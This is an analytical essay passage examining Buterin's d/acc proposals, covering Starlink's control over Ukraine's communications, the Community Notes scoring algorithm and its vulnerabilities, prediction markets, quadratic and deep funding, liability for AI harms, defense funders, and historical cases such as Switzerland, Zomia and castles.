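Buterin's main example of resilient communications is Starlink, SpaceX's network of small satellites. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that used a satellite run by Viasat, another American company. Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, for help, and the first Starlink terminals arrived within days. Hospitals, local governments and soldiers have since used Starlink where bombing or power cuts have knocked out cables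 and phone masts.

Starlink terminals are spread across Ukraine, but SpaceX decides where they work. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a sea-drone attack on Russia's fleet, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

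Reuters reported in July 2025, citing three people familiar with the order, that Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive in the fall of 2022. According to Reuters, at least 100 terminals lost service, and troops lost contact with drones and struggled to aim artillery. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, Musk cut a connection soldiers already relied on, which is worse than declining to add one for a new attack.

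Governments can use the same chokepoint. In February 2025 Reuters reported that during talks about Ukraine's minerals, American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting the country's access to Starlink. Musk denied this. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse without Starlink, so such a threat could work even if nobody carried it out. Accidents can also cut access, as in July 2025, when a software failure took the network down worldwide for about two and a half hours.

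Central control has also helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began limiting Starlink service in the country to registered terminals, which cut off many that Russian forces had been using. A network that nobody could switch off would have kept serving both armies.

Starlink made it much harder to cut off Ukraine's communications, and Ukraine would have been wrong to refuse it in 2022. But Starlink meets only half of Buterin's standard, because it protects people by making them depend on a central authority. A second satellite company would reduce that dependence only for people who also had its equipment, since a Starlink dish cannot connect to a rival's satellites. Cables, radio links and phone masts with backup batteries have different owners and fail for different reasons.

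### How Community Notes selects notes

Musk also controls X, which runs Community Notes, Buterin's favorite defense against deception. Volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate each other's notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

The main algorithm predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

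- μ is the baseline, or the general level of ratings.
- i_u is the leniency of rater u, since some people approve of nearly everything.
- i_n is the quality of note n.
- f_u × f_n is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. It is positive when they agree and negative when they disagree.

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program searches for the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. It infers viewpoints from which people tend to rate notes alike, without data on who is liberal or conservative. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) explains that the two ends of the viewpoint scale do not stand for named political camps.

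Suppose the baseline is 0.2 and 50 equally lenient people rate two notes. Forty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have a viewpoint of −1.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group rating it helpful | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Smaller group rating it helpful | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 80% |
| Viewpoint of the note (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Quality before the penalty | 0.3 | 0.6 |
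| Quality after the penalty | 0.25 | 0.51 |

For Note A, the larger group's average rating is 1 = 0.2 + i_n + f_n, and the smaller group's is 0 = 0.2 + i_n − f_n. Solving the two equations gives a quality (i_n) of 0.3 and a viewpoint (f_n) of 0.5. Much of Note A's support came from people who already agreed with it, and the algorithm excludes that support from the quality score. Both groups like Note B equally, so its approval counts as quality.

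The last row uses a formula from *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). The penalty has about the same effect as adding nine ratings of zero quality, so a note with k ratings keeps k/(k + 9) of its score. X shows a note only if its quality term is at least 0.40, its viewpoint term is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. X would show Note B but not Note A, although a simple vote would treat them the same.

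The penalty also makes popular posts easier to correct than obscure ones. A note with an underlying quality of 0.6 needs 18 ratings to pass, while one with 0.45 needs 72. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that failed only the quality threshold, and a third would pass with enough additional ratings like those they already had. Most will never get them, since 69% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established raters after three days.

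### Accuracy and manipulation

The notes that appear are usually right, at least on Covid vaccines, the subject that researchers have checked most carefully. In a 2024 study, medical professionals judged 97% of a sample of these notes to be entirely accurate, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. But claims about vaccine safety can be checked against a large scientific literature, and no such literature exists for a claim about yesterday's battle.

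Accurate notes that never appear are a bigger problem. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated the algorithm with realistic raters and found that it suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes. Laprevotte, citing the same work, reports that a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the notes it targeted.

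People have already tried to organize votes against community notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel owner who asked his more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note correcting one of his posts. The note had earned its helpful status in about three hours and lost it about a day later. Reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and another.

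Changing the algorithm can make one kind of manipulation harder and another easier. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence for several notes that X has already shown. In his tests, adding this rule meant that one established account could suppress 6% of targeted notes, down from 24%, but five accounts could get 18% published, up from 4%. Goyal and colleagues would instead give more weight to raters whose past ratings tracked quality well. Their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to reach the same accuracy on heavily rated notes.

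Outsiders can run such tests because X publishes the code and the ratings. This openness is a safeguard against a biased owner, since researchers might notice if the owner secretly changed the scoring. But the system is not independent of X, which still decides whether to display notes at all.

### Speed and effect on sharing

Most corrections come late. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that posts that received a helpful note waited a median of 15.3 hours for it. Laprevotte puts the average at 26 hours and reports that only 9% of notes appear. On health topics, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 88% of notes. *Better with Experience* (2026) found shorter waits for health notes, about 6 to 7 hours at each stage.

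Slaughter and colleagues (2025, cited by Miller and colleagues) found that posts were reposted 46% less after a note appeared than similar posts without one. The evidence for the platform as a whole is weaker. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that the same team found a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts in one analysis and no effect on engagement with misinformation in a later one.

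Delay can explain much of this conflict. Studies that Laprevotte cites found that about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened by the time its note appeared. If a note prevents 46% of the remaining 20%, total engagement falls by about 9%. Laprevotte also cites a finding that 91% of posts with a proposed note never display one. If the posts that display notes are about as popular as those that don't, the reduction across all of these posts would be under 1%. Notes can therefore substantially reduce engagement with a post after they appear but barely change how much misinformation people see overall.

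Notes can also have unwanted effects. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reviews evidence that they provoke angrier replies and can bring more likes and followers to the account they correct.

AI has made writing Community Notes much faster. Since September 2025, X has let outside developers' AI systems propose notes, and the number shown each day has risen by 86%. Miller and colleagues, who run the program, built the most productive of these systems. In June 2026 it wrote 52% of the notes shown on X, using 22% of volunteers' ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time.

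Human raters still decide which notes appear, so AI has moved the bottleneck from writing notes to rating them. One person can post a lie in seconds, but a correction needs about ten volunteers to read and rate it. Influence is also newly concentrated in X, whose own AI system now writes about half of the notes that readers see. Its developers designed it to write notes that raters will approve, which are usually but not always true. Outsiders can compete, and X's team has published its system's code, but only 19 AI accounts were active in June 2026, some of them X's own.

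### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting it. Buterin values these markets because they can show how important an event is before experts agree.

Prediction markets have a good record, but not one that is clearly better than the alternatives. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008), in *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, compared market prices with 964 polls over five US presidential elections and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. Erikson and Wlezien (2008), in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, found that polls did better than markets once the polls were adjusted for the way early leads usually shrink.

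Manipulating a busy market is expensive because other traders can bet against the false price, but someone willing to lose money can still do it. In the last two weeks of the 2012 election, a single trader placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney on the Intrade exchange and lost nearly $4 million, according to Rothschild and Sethi's *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016). Markets with few traders are much cheaper to move. Buterin suggests that AI traders could fill them, which would help if the AIs had independent information and did not all make the same mistakes.

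Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. In March 2025, Polymarket settled a $7 million market as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it had not. Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, and one large holder cast about a quarter of the votes. The process had no central authority but still gave one rich participant far too much influence.

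### Whether these tools are really defenses

Buterin has conceded that the word "defensive" fits some of these tools only loosely. In *d/acc* he separates "defensive" social technology, which keeps discussion healthy when someone is attacking it, from "progressive" social technology, which helps a community make better judgments. He sees similar ideas behind both, but says Community Notes is built for hostile settings and Pol.is for friendlier ones.

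Scam warnings are a good example of defensive technology because the thief, the victim and the loss are all easy to identify. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask already blocks known scam sites, and Buterin wants wallets and browsers to include such protection by default. Whoever maintains the list of blocked sites could abuse it, but users can limit that power if they can override a warning or choose another list.

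Community Notes is a harder case because its algorithm tests whether people who usually disagree both find a correction helpful, not whether the post is false or its author meant to deceive. When both sides share a mistake, the system will not correct it. If it had existed in early 2020, raters on both sides might have rejected a note saying that Covid was airborne, because the note would have contradicted the World Health Organization.

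Calling these tools defense also implies that a false post is an attack, which makes it easier to justify silencing its author. Buterin hopes the tools will make such silencing unnecessary. Community Notes adds a reply and leaves the post up, so it doesn't silence anyone. Funders could support it for that reason without calling it defense, and judge it by whether readers end up better informed.

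## How defensive technology is funded and encouraged

Volunteers rate Community Notes for free, but vaccines, air filters and software repairs need funding. Markets fund these protections well when the buyer gets most of the benefit, as when a household buys an air purifier or a bank fixes its software to reduce theft. They do much worse when most of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid. A repair to a free program protects everyone who uses it, and a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others.

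### Why markets pay for too little defense

The free-rider problem, in which people benefit from something without helping to pay for it, gets worse as more people benefit. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) shows why. Suppose 100 people share a building, and spending F dollars on cleaner air gives each of them a benefit worth 2√F dollars. The next dollar spent is then worth 1/√F dollars to each person. A selfish resident gives only while that is more than a dollar, so giving stops when F reaches $1. The next dollar is worth 100/√F dollars to the whole group, so they would do best to keep spending until F reaches $10,000. That would give them $20,000 in benefits for $10,000, while acting separately gives them only $200 in benefits for $1.

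Companies usually make money from a technology by excluding people who don't pay, through patents, subscriptions or secret code. These methods give the company control over the people who depend on it, which d/acc is supposed to avoid. In *d/acc*, Buterin accepts that minimizing central control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models". He says some of Balvi's grant recipients have built successful businesses on open-source work, but other important projects need continuing support.

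Governments can instead fund defensive technology by taxing everyone. But Buterin and colleagues point out that majority voting tends to neglect projects that matter a lot to a small group, or whose value few people understand yet. Protection against a disease that doesn't exist yet is one example.

Nielsen thinks d/acc leaves open how to make safety more profitable. He argues that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Stronger patents could achieve that, but they would also increase central control. A government could avoid that increase by offering a large prize for a vaccine with a public recipe. Buterin has also suggested forcing companies to share technology, but this "mandatory diffusion" would not pay anyone to develop it.

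### Quadratic funding

Buterin's best-known answer is quadratic funding, in which a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets (100 × √1)² = $10,000. If one person gives $100, it gets (√100)² = $100. Donors give $100 in total either way, and a matching pool supplies the other $9,900 in the first case.

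The formula fixes the problem in the shared building. When all 100 residents are giving $1, any one who gives slightly more raises the project's total by 100 times the increase. At that level of funding, an extra dollar for the project is worth one cent to each resident, so the resident who gives more gains exactly as much as the increase costs them. Everyone therefore stops at $1, and the project gets the ideal $10,000.

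This kind of matching works only if people act independently, the organizers can tell them apart and the matching pool is large enough. Real pools are limited, so organizers scale the matches down. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source projects around Ethereum, has run the best-known rounds. In *Gitcoin Grants Round 9* (2021), Buterin reports that more than 12,000 people gave $1.38 million to 812 projects, which shared another $500,000 in matching funds.

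Quadratic funding gives more money to projects with more donors, so people can gain by inventing donors. Someone who splits $100 among 100 fake accounts directs $10,000 instead of $100. People can also cheat by colluding. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) analyzes two people who each run a project and have $100 to give. If they fund only their own projects, they just get their money back. If each splits the $100 evenly between the two projects, each project receives (√50 + √50)² = $200, a profit of $100 apiece. If one of them breaks the deal and puts the full $100 into their own project, that person makes $191 while the partner loses $50. The risk of betrayal might deter strangers, but friends who meet in every round can probably trust each other.

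Gitcoin's team judged more than 15% of contributions in round 9 to be probably fraudulent and spent about $33,000 so that no project would lose money because of it. By round 14, the *GR14 Governance Brief* listed $879,000, or 25.4%, as mitigated fraud. Much of this fraud came from people hoping that projects would later reward their donors with free tokens.

Gitcoin kept its detection methods secret because cheaters could evade a published algorithm. Buterin worried that this would let a closed group adjust the results as it saw fit. He proposed a cryptographic secret ballot called MACI, which lets donors secretly change the key they sign with. A donor can then show a briber a contribution that the system will ignore, so bribes stop being worth paying. Anyone can check that the system counted correctly, but its operator can still see who gave to whom. A secret ballot also doesn't stop one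 person from opening 100 accounts, so somebody still has to check identities.

Even honest donors may choose badly. Buterin concedes that quadratic funding tends to become a popularity contest, where teams spend much of their time campaigning and donors overlook software that works in the background. He also expected worse results in fields where donors lack expertise, such as medicine. Still, crowds will pay for some defenses, at least in an emergency. In Gitcoin's spring 2020 round, a project for open-source ventilators and masks received $20,232, and one for hackers who report flaws instead of exploiting them received $18,823.

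### The quarrel over negative votes

In the round before that, the early leader among media projects was a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum and argued with Bitcoin supporters. Its projected match passed $20,000 before falling to $11,316. Many people thought this was absurd. In *A Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 4*, republished on HackerNoon, Buterin blamed the mechanism for letting people support a project but not oppose it. In the same round, $24 of Ethereum supporters' money went to someone promoting a rival cryptocurrency. Buterin wrote in the 2023 essay that a fully neutral system would fund both sides of a war.

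Buterin proposed letting donors subtract the square roots of their contributions instead of adding them. In the earlier example, if 20 more people each paid $1 to oppose the project, it would receive (100 − 20)² = $6,400. Their $20 would cost the project $3,600, which would go to other projects. In *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, Buterin argues that this is fair because the alternative, opposing a project by funding all of its rivals, is much more expensive.

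Gitcoin tried negative voting in the next round, but so few people cast negative votes that they barely affected the results, according to Buterin's review, *Reviewing the Gitcoin Grants Round 5* (HackerNoon, 2020). Some opponents of the idea deliberately gave money to every project that had received a negative vote. Gitcoin later wrote that negative voting "didn't fare well".

Buterin concluded that people find it much harder to share decisions about harm than about benefit, and that even very democratic organizations often leave decisions about harm to a central board. This is a serious problem for d/acc because a defense fund has to reject projects that mostly help attackers. A small board with published criteria is probably the best available option, but its members could veto everyone else's choices.

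### Deep funding

Deep funding, Buterin's more recent mechanism, is meant to reward useful software that few people have heard of. It begins with a map of which projects depend on which others. Jurors then compare two projects at a time, deciding which is more valuable and by how much. Buterin prefers such narrow questions because people answer broad ones badly. In one study, people offered about $80 to save birds whether there were 2,000 or 200,000.

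The answers rarely fit together perfectly. Suppose jurors rate project A as four times as valuable as B, B as twice as valuable as C, and A as five times as valuable as C. The first two answers imply that A is worth eight times as much as C, not five. One compromise is to choose the shares that minimize the squared errors in the logarithms of these ratios. This gives A 68% of the money, B 20% and C 12%.

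According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding*, Buterin's initial sponsorship was $250,000, and the first map had more than 40,000 links. Jurors could not compare that many, so AI models propose values for the whole map, and the models that best match the jurors' answers on a small sample determine the rest.

*Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, describes a grant scheme that changed from a contest between models to a prediction market because contestants could enter several models and win with whichever happened to do well. In the market, traders buy shares that pay more if jurors rate a project highly. A project that buys its own shares to inflate its grant should lose money to traders who know the shares are overpriced.

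*Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes a $350,000 round run this way. In its example, a project with a 10% share gets $35,000. If jurors consider its work 80% original, it keeps $28,000 and the other $7,000 goes to the software it relies on.

When the organizers described the round, traders had placed only $1,500 in bets. One percentage point of the fund is worth $3,500, so a project could lose money on its bets and still gain more from the fund than it lost. Honest traders can prevent this only if there are enough of them with enough money.

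The jurors are another weak point. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 people. When two jurors saw the same pair of core Ethereum projects, they picked the same one 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 89% for a more varied set of projects, but high agreement does not show that the jurors were right, since they may share a preference for familiar names.

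Jurors also exaggerated. When they compared two projects, the median answer was that one was five times as valuable as the other, but the values that best fit all the answers implied a median ratio of only 1.8, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict* by Allan Niemerg, who built a new app for the jurors. One juror rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix, and Solidity ended up with about a quarter of the money.

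Niemerg's app gives jurors AI-written summaries, which they liked, and an AI's suggested answer. The suggestion may reduce wild guesses, but it makes it harder to tell whether the models are learning from jurors' own judgments or from copied AI answers. Only about 20 jurors completed the process, even though Buterin publicized the app. Niemerg concluded that motivation was a bigger obstacle than the software, and recommended requiring projects to supply a juror before receiving money. A committee of three, including one of the round's operators, decides which judgments count.

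David Gasquez, whose model helped produce the app's suggestions, objects in his notes on *Deep Funding* that nobody has a way to test whether the final shares are good. Without such a test, nobody can show that deep funding works better than an ordinary committee.

Within d/acc, deep funding is most promising for paying the maintainers of existing software. It is much less suitable for vaccines or air cleaning. Software usually comes with a list of the other programs it needs, but nobody has a comparable map of the earlier research a vaccine depends on. Jurors can also only judge projects that already exist.

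### Making people pay for harm

Legal liability makes people pay when they cause harm or fail to prevent it. Unlike grants, which reward people for protecting others, liability doesn't require donors or a panel to choose between projects. Buterin considers making four groups liable when AI causes damage.

Buterin likes user liability best because users decide what the AI does. It would encourage developers to build tools that follow instructions closely, and it would give companies less reason to monitor their customers. But many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so society should be willing to spend up to that much to prevent it. A user with $1 million can't lose more than that, so the user's expected loss is only $10,000. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company has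 enough to lose and will demand safe products. This is a good answer for accidents at large companies, but it does little about an anonymous user who wants to cause harm.

Deployers, which offer AI as a service, usually have more money than users, but there is no deployer to sue when someone runs an open-weights model at home. Developers have money too, but they can't control what others do with a model they have released. Buterin finds these gaps tolerable because he expects the most powerful models to be closed, and he thinks people who keep more control over a system should bear more responsibility for it. The main argument against suing either group is that fear of lawsuits encourages them to check identities, watch customers and shut out whole countries. Large companies can also afford lawyers and insurance that a small competitor can't.

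His most original proposal is to make owners liable if an AI hijacks their equipment. This would push hospitals, data centers and laboratories to improve their security, but it would also punish victims, some of whom couldn't have prevented the attack. A hospital, for example, can't repair a flaw in software it bought from someone else. It would be fairer to limit liability to owners who neglected reasonable precautions, and to extend it to their suppliers. Compulsory insurance could cover damage that owners can't afford, but insurers would then decide what security everyone needs.

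Buterin acknowledges that liability does little about militaries, which he considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. Liability is better suited to common, limited harms such as data theft, where the victims are alive to sue and the defendant can pay.

### Who is paying now

Most of the money available for defense comes through more conventional routes. Entrepreneur First's def/acc program offers new companies up to $250,000 in return for a stake. The investor directory F4 Fund reports that Entrepreneur First raised $200 million in March 2026 and can invest up to $5 million more in companies that grow, but most of that money is not reserved for defense. Microsoft gives the incubator's startups cloud-computing credits. Investing for a stake works best for products with paying customers, such as security software.

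The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, looks for projects that companies won't build quickly enough. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) includes seven plans for security projects, among them better detection of new pathogens and automated repair of open-source code. In January 2026, IFP invited more proposals, offering authors $10,000 for each one it publishes, along with help finding donors and a project leader. These payments are small, and other funders must pay to carry out the plans.

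Governments can spend far more. DARPA awarded $8.5 million to the top three teams in its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, and the finalists released their systems as open source. That same month, the US health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

AI companies and their foundations now have even larger sums to give. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, which then owned about 26% of OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", meaning protection against the risks of AI. Anthropic promised participants in Project Glasswing up to $100 million in credits to use its model, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic would probably have done more good by offering fewer credits and giving more cash to open-source maintainers.

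Buterin said in January 2026 that he had set aside 16,384 ether, then worth about $45 million, to spend over several years on open and verifiable technology. This is many times what his own funding mechanisms distribute. Gitcoin's round in late 2025, for example, had $1.235 million in matching money, according to a proposal on the voting site Goverland. Gitcoin dissolved its main business unit that year and continued on minimal resources, according to another proposal on the site.

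| Source of money | Size | Method | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gitcoin's late-2025 round | $1.235 million in matching money | Quadratic and deep funding | About 500 juror judgments for the deep funding part |
| Entrepreneur First | Up to $250,000 per new company | Investment in startups | A group of startups with a defensive theme |
| IFP | $10,000 per published plan | Writing plans and finding donors | Seven security plans in the 2025 collection |
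| DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | $8.5 million for the top three teams | Prizes | 43 planted flaws patched in the final |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience | Grants | A commitment, not money already spent |
| Buterin | About $45 million set aside in 2026 | Personal giving | Earlier gifts helped bring a Covid vaccine to human trials |

The sums cover different periods and purposes, so they are not a basis for ranking the programs by value for money. Little of the money goes through mechanisms designed to spread decisions widely, such as Gitcoin's matching pool. The OpenAI Foundation's commitment is about 20,000 times as large as that pool.

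### Whether a few funders can disperse power

Quadratic funding spreads decisions among many donors, but it still needs somebody rich to fill the matching pool. In the example with 100 donors, 99% of the money comes from the pool. Whoever fills it can choose which kinds of projects are eligible and can stop paying. Other philanthropists prefer to concentrate decisions. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* seeks funds that could grow to $100 million or more, each led by one accountable person. This makes it clear who is responsible for a failure, but gives one person a lot of influence over what gets built.

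Having several funders helps if they decide independently. Suppose ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a sound but unusual project. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If they all follow the same adviser, it is 20%. A crash in technology investments could also hurt several funders at once, since Buterin's wealth is largely in ether and the OpenAI Foundation's is largely in OpenAI shares. The foundation also has a financial reason to prefer defenses that let AI companies keep growing over defenses that would require them to slow down.

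State funding has the advantage that voters can replace the officials who control it, but an election can also end support for a project that needs ten years. Relying on states and rich donors is compatible with d/acc as long as people can keep using what these funders paid for after the money stops. A published vaccine recipe meets that condition because its funder can't take it back. A network of laboratories that looks for new pathogens needs money every month to keep running, so it should have enough separate funders to survive losing any one of them.

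## Whether easy defense leads to freer government

Buterin wants people to fund defensive technology partly because he thinks it changes how governments behave. He writes in *d/acc* that free and decentralized systems do best "when defense is easy", and that the usual alternative is "rule by the strongest". If he is right, better defenses would protect political freedom as well as lives.

### From cheap defense to free government

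Buterin states the beginning and end of this argument but leaves most of the middle to his examples. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

1. Defense is cheap, so conquering a neighbor usually costs more than it brings in.
2. Small communities can therefore survive beside large ones without joining an empire or raising a huge army.
3. With many independent communities, every ruler has rivals, and people who dislike one government can move to another.
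4. Rulers who want to keep their people, and the taxes those people pay, have to treat them better.

The last two steps depend on how easily people can leave. Suppose a neighboring ruler takes 10% of a family's income, and moving there would cost the equivalent of another 5% a year. The family's own ruler can then take up to 15% before the family is better off leaving. If a guarded border raises the cost of moving to 40%, the ruler can take up to 50%.

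Buterin seems to have something like this in mind in *My techno-optimism*, where he writes that ideally voluntary trade is easy and invasion is difficult. But a fortified border can block both trade and invasion. East Germany called the Berlin Wall an "anti-fascist protection rampart", but built it to stop East Germans from leaving.

### Switzerland and Montenegro

Switzerland is Buterin's most obvious example. Its cantons, or provinces, have a great deal of power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many people do not know who the president is. He credits excellent political strategy and the mountains, which he told 80,000 Hours protected the country when the Nazis surrounded it. Historians also cite other reasons Germany didn't invade, including its use of Swiss banks, factories and Alpine railways.

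Switzerland's mountains help explain why it survived, but they don't explain when its people became free. For centuries a few families ran Bern and Lucerne, and Swiss cantons ruled places such as Vaud, Thurgau and Ticino as subject territories. A successful French invasion ended that arrangement in 1798 and helped free Vaud. The modern federal state dates from 1848, after a short civil war, and women could not vote in national elections until 1971.

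Acemoglu and Robinson (2023), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, offer a different explanation. In their model, elites build up the state's capacity to tax, provide services and control people, while citizens build up their capacity to organize and resist. Both kinds of capacity are easier to expand once a group has a certain amount. The state becomes despotic if elites start far ahead, and stays weak if citizens do. When the two are fairly evenly matched, each keeps building to avoid falling behind, which produces an "inclusive" state that is capable and responsive.

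Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three outcomes with Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland, which they argue diverged despite similar underlying conditions. Prussia is a poor test of Buterin's argument because much of it was an open plain, so he would predict its despotism. Montenegro is a better test because its mountains made it very hard for the Ottoman Empire to control. Yet its clans fought blood feuds and for a long time had almost no central government. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, democracy cannot easily arise under such a weak state because the state's institutions can't carry out what people decide.

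Their model also implies that outside threats affect government differently in different countries. A shock that strengthens the state can start a productive contest where the state was weak, or push a balanced country into despotism. By the same logic, if easier defense reduces rulers' need for a strong state, it could weaken a despot's control or leave a balanced country with a state too weak to do its job. Three selected histories cannot prove the model, but Montenegro's shows that protection from conquest does not reliably produce government like Switzerland's.

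### The hills of Zomia

Zomia is a name for the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) that many people there descended from people who had fled lowland kingdoms to escape taxes, forced labor and slavery. The hills made pursuit difficult, and the inhabitants also protected themselves by moving their fields often and growing root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or carry away.

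This fits Buterin's argument better than Switzerland does, because Scott describes people using easy defenses to avoid a ruler. Scott thought the pattern had largely ended by the 1950s, as roads, aircraft and modern communications let states reach into the hills. That supports Buterin's view that technology can make people easier or harder to rule, as terrain once did.

The historian Victor Lieberman objected in 2010 that Scott had too little evidence for treating so many hill people as refugees. Similar ways of life existed in the interior of Borneo, where there were no comparable lowland states to flee. If Lieberman is right, the hills may more often have sheltered societies that were already different than created free ones.

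The hills were not uniformly free either. Some upland groups raided their neighbors for slaves. The anthropologist Edmund Leach, who studied the Kachin of northern Burma, described communities that shifted between rule by hereditary chiefs and a more equal system without them, even though the terrain stayed the same. Acemoglu and Robinson accept Scott's point that strong societies can keep states weak, but they argue that citizens become stronger still when they contend with a capable state. Zomia is evidence that defense can help people avoid government, but not that it gives them a say in one.

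### The steppe

Buterin considers the Eurasian steppe the opposite of a utopia, a place where people conquer or are conquered. The best support for this comes from the steppe's neighbors. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, argued in 2009 that farming societies united into large states partly to resist mounted raiders, and that most of the largest empires before 1800 arose near the steppe. A large empire leaves its subjects with fewer other governments to move to, though it is not necessarily more oppressive than a small kingdom.

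The open steppe helped conquerors, but it also made it easier for their subjects to leave. Herders could take their animals and abandon a khan they disliked, so khans had to win followers by sharing plunder and granting privileges. The Cossacks, many of them runaway serfs from Russia and Poland, formed communities on the southern steppe that elected their own leaders. They were not peaceful, but many were freer than the serfs they had left behind.

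### The sea

Buterin also draws on the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers. *By Land or by Sea* (Paine, 2025) argues that an ocean protects freedom partly by making a large army unnecessary. Britain could rely on its navy, so it avoided a "potentially coup-generating ground force". Continental powers that try to dominate their neighbors put the army's needs first, entrench authoritarian rule and invent threats to justify that rule.

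This adds to Buterin's argument by explaining how danger from outside can change politics at home. A navy can sink an invasion fleet, but a king can't easily use it to arrest members of parliament. England's Bill of Rights of 1689 barred the king from keeping an army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. However, that settlement followed a successful invasion. William of Orange had landed with a Dutch army the year before, invited by leading Englishmen, and King James II had fled.

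Japan is an even harder case. In Paine's account, it prospered under a maritime trading order, adopted a continental strategy in the 1930s and built an empire on the Asian mainland, then returned to the maritime approach after 1945. Its geography did not change. From the seventeenth century to the nineteenth, the sea made Japan hard to invade, but its shoguns still strictly limited foreign trade and travel.

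Maritime powers have also denied others the freedom they had at home. Britain governed hundreds of millions of people in India who had no vote in Parliament, and Athens, Paine's earliest example, collected tribute from other cities. In *The end of maritime power*, Quiggin (2024) argues that Britain and then the United States made up rules that benefited them and treated these as sacred principles. He also thinks navies lost their military value once aircraft and missiles could cross vast distances. If he is right, the sea protects countries much less than it once did.

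The sea may have encouraged democracy more by connecting people than by protecting them. In *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy* (2022), John Gerring and colleagues found that places closer to natural harbors tended to become more democratic. They attribute this to the movement of people, goods and ideas, along with effects on armies and states. Harbors let in invaders as well as traders, so this finding supports the part of Buterin's ideal about easy trade more clearly than the part about difficult invasion.

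### The problem of the castle

Castles favored defense about as strongly as any technology of their time, since a small garrison could hold off a much larger force for months. But after 1066 the Normans built hundreds of castles in England, many to control the people they had just conquered. A lord's men could ride out to collect rents and punish resistance, then return behind walls that villagers could not breach. During a civil war in the following century, the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle complained that lords forced people to build castles and then filled them with "devils and evil men".

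Historians disagree about how much castles changed society. Georges Duby described lords in France around the year 1000 using castles to take over courts and impose new burdens on free peasants. Dominique Barthélemy argued that the change was slower and looks greater in the surviving documents than it was. Neither historian describes castles as making the people around them freer.

Buterin excludes feudalism in a single clause, saying he wants defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". The exclusion has some basis, since d/acc has always required more than defense. *reply to vitalik on d acc* (2025) describes two separate scales, one from offense to defense and the other from technology that suits big groups to technology that suits small ones.

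The castle was both defensive and decentralized, since a small group could run it without relying on a central authority. Medieval Europe had thousands of castles and many weak kings, so power was widely dispersed among lords. Buterin can exclude the castle only by requiring that a technology also be "democratic". That requirement is reasonable in a list of things he wants people to build, but it is circular as evidence that defense produces democracy, because it rules out any defense that produced something else.

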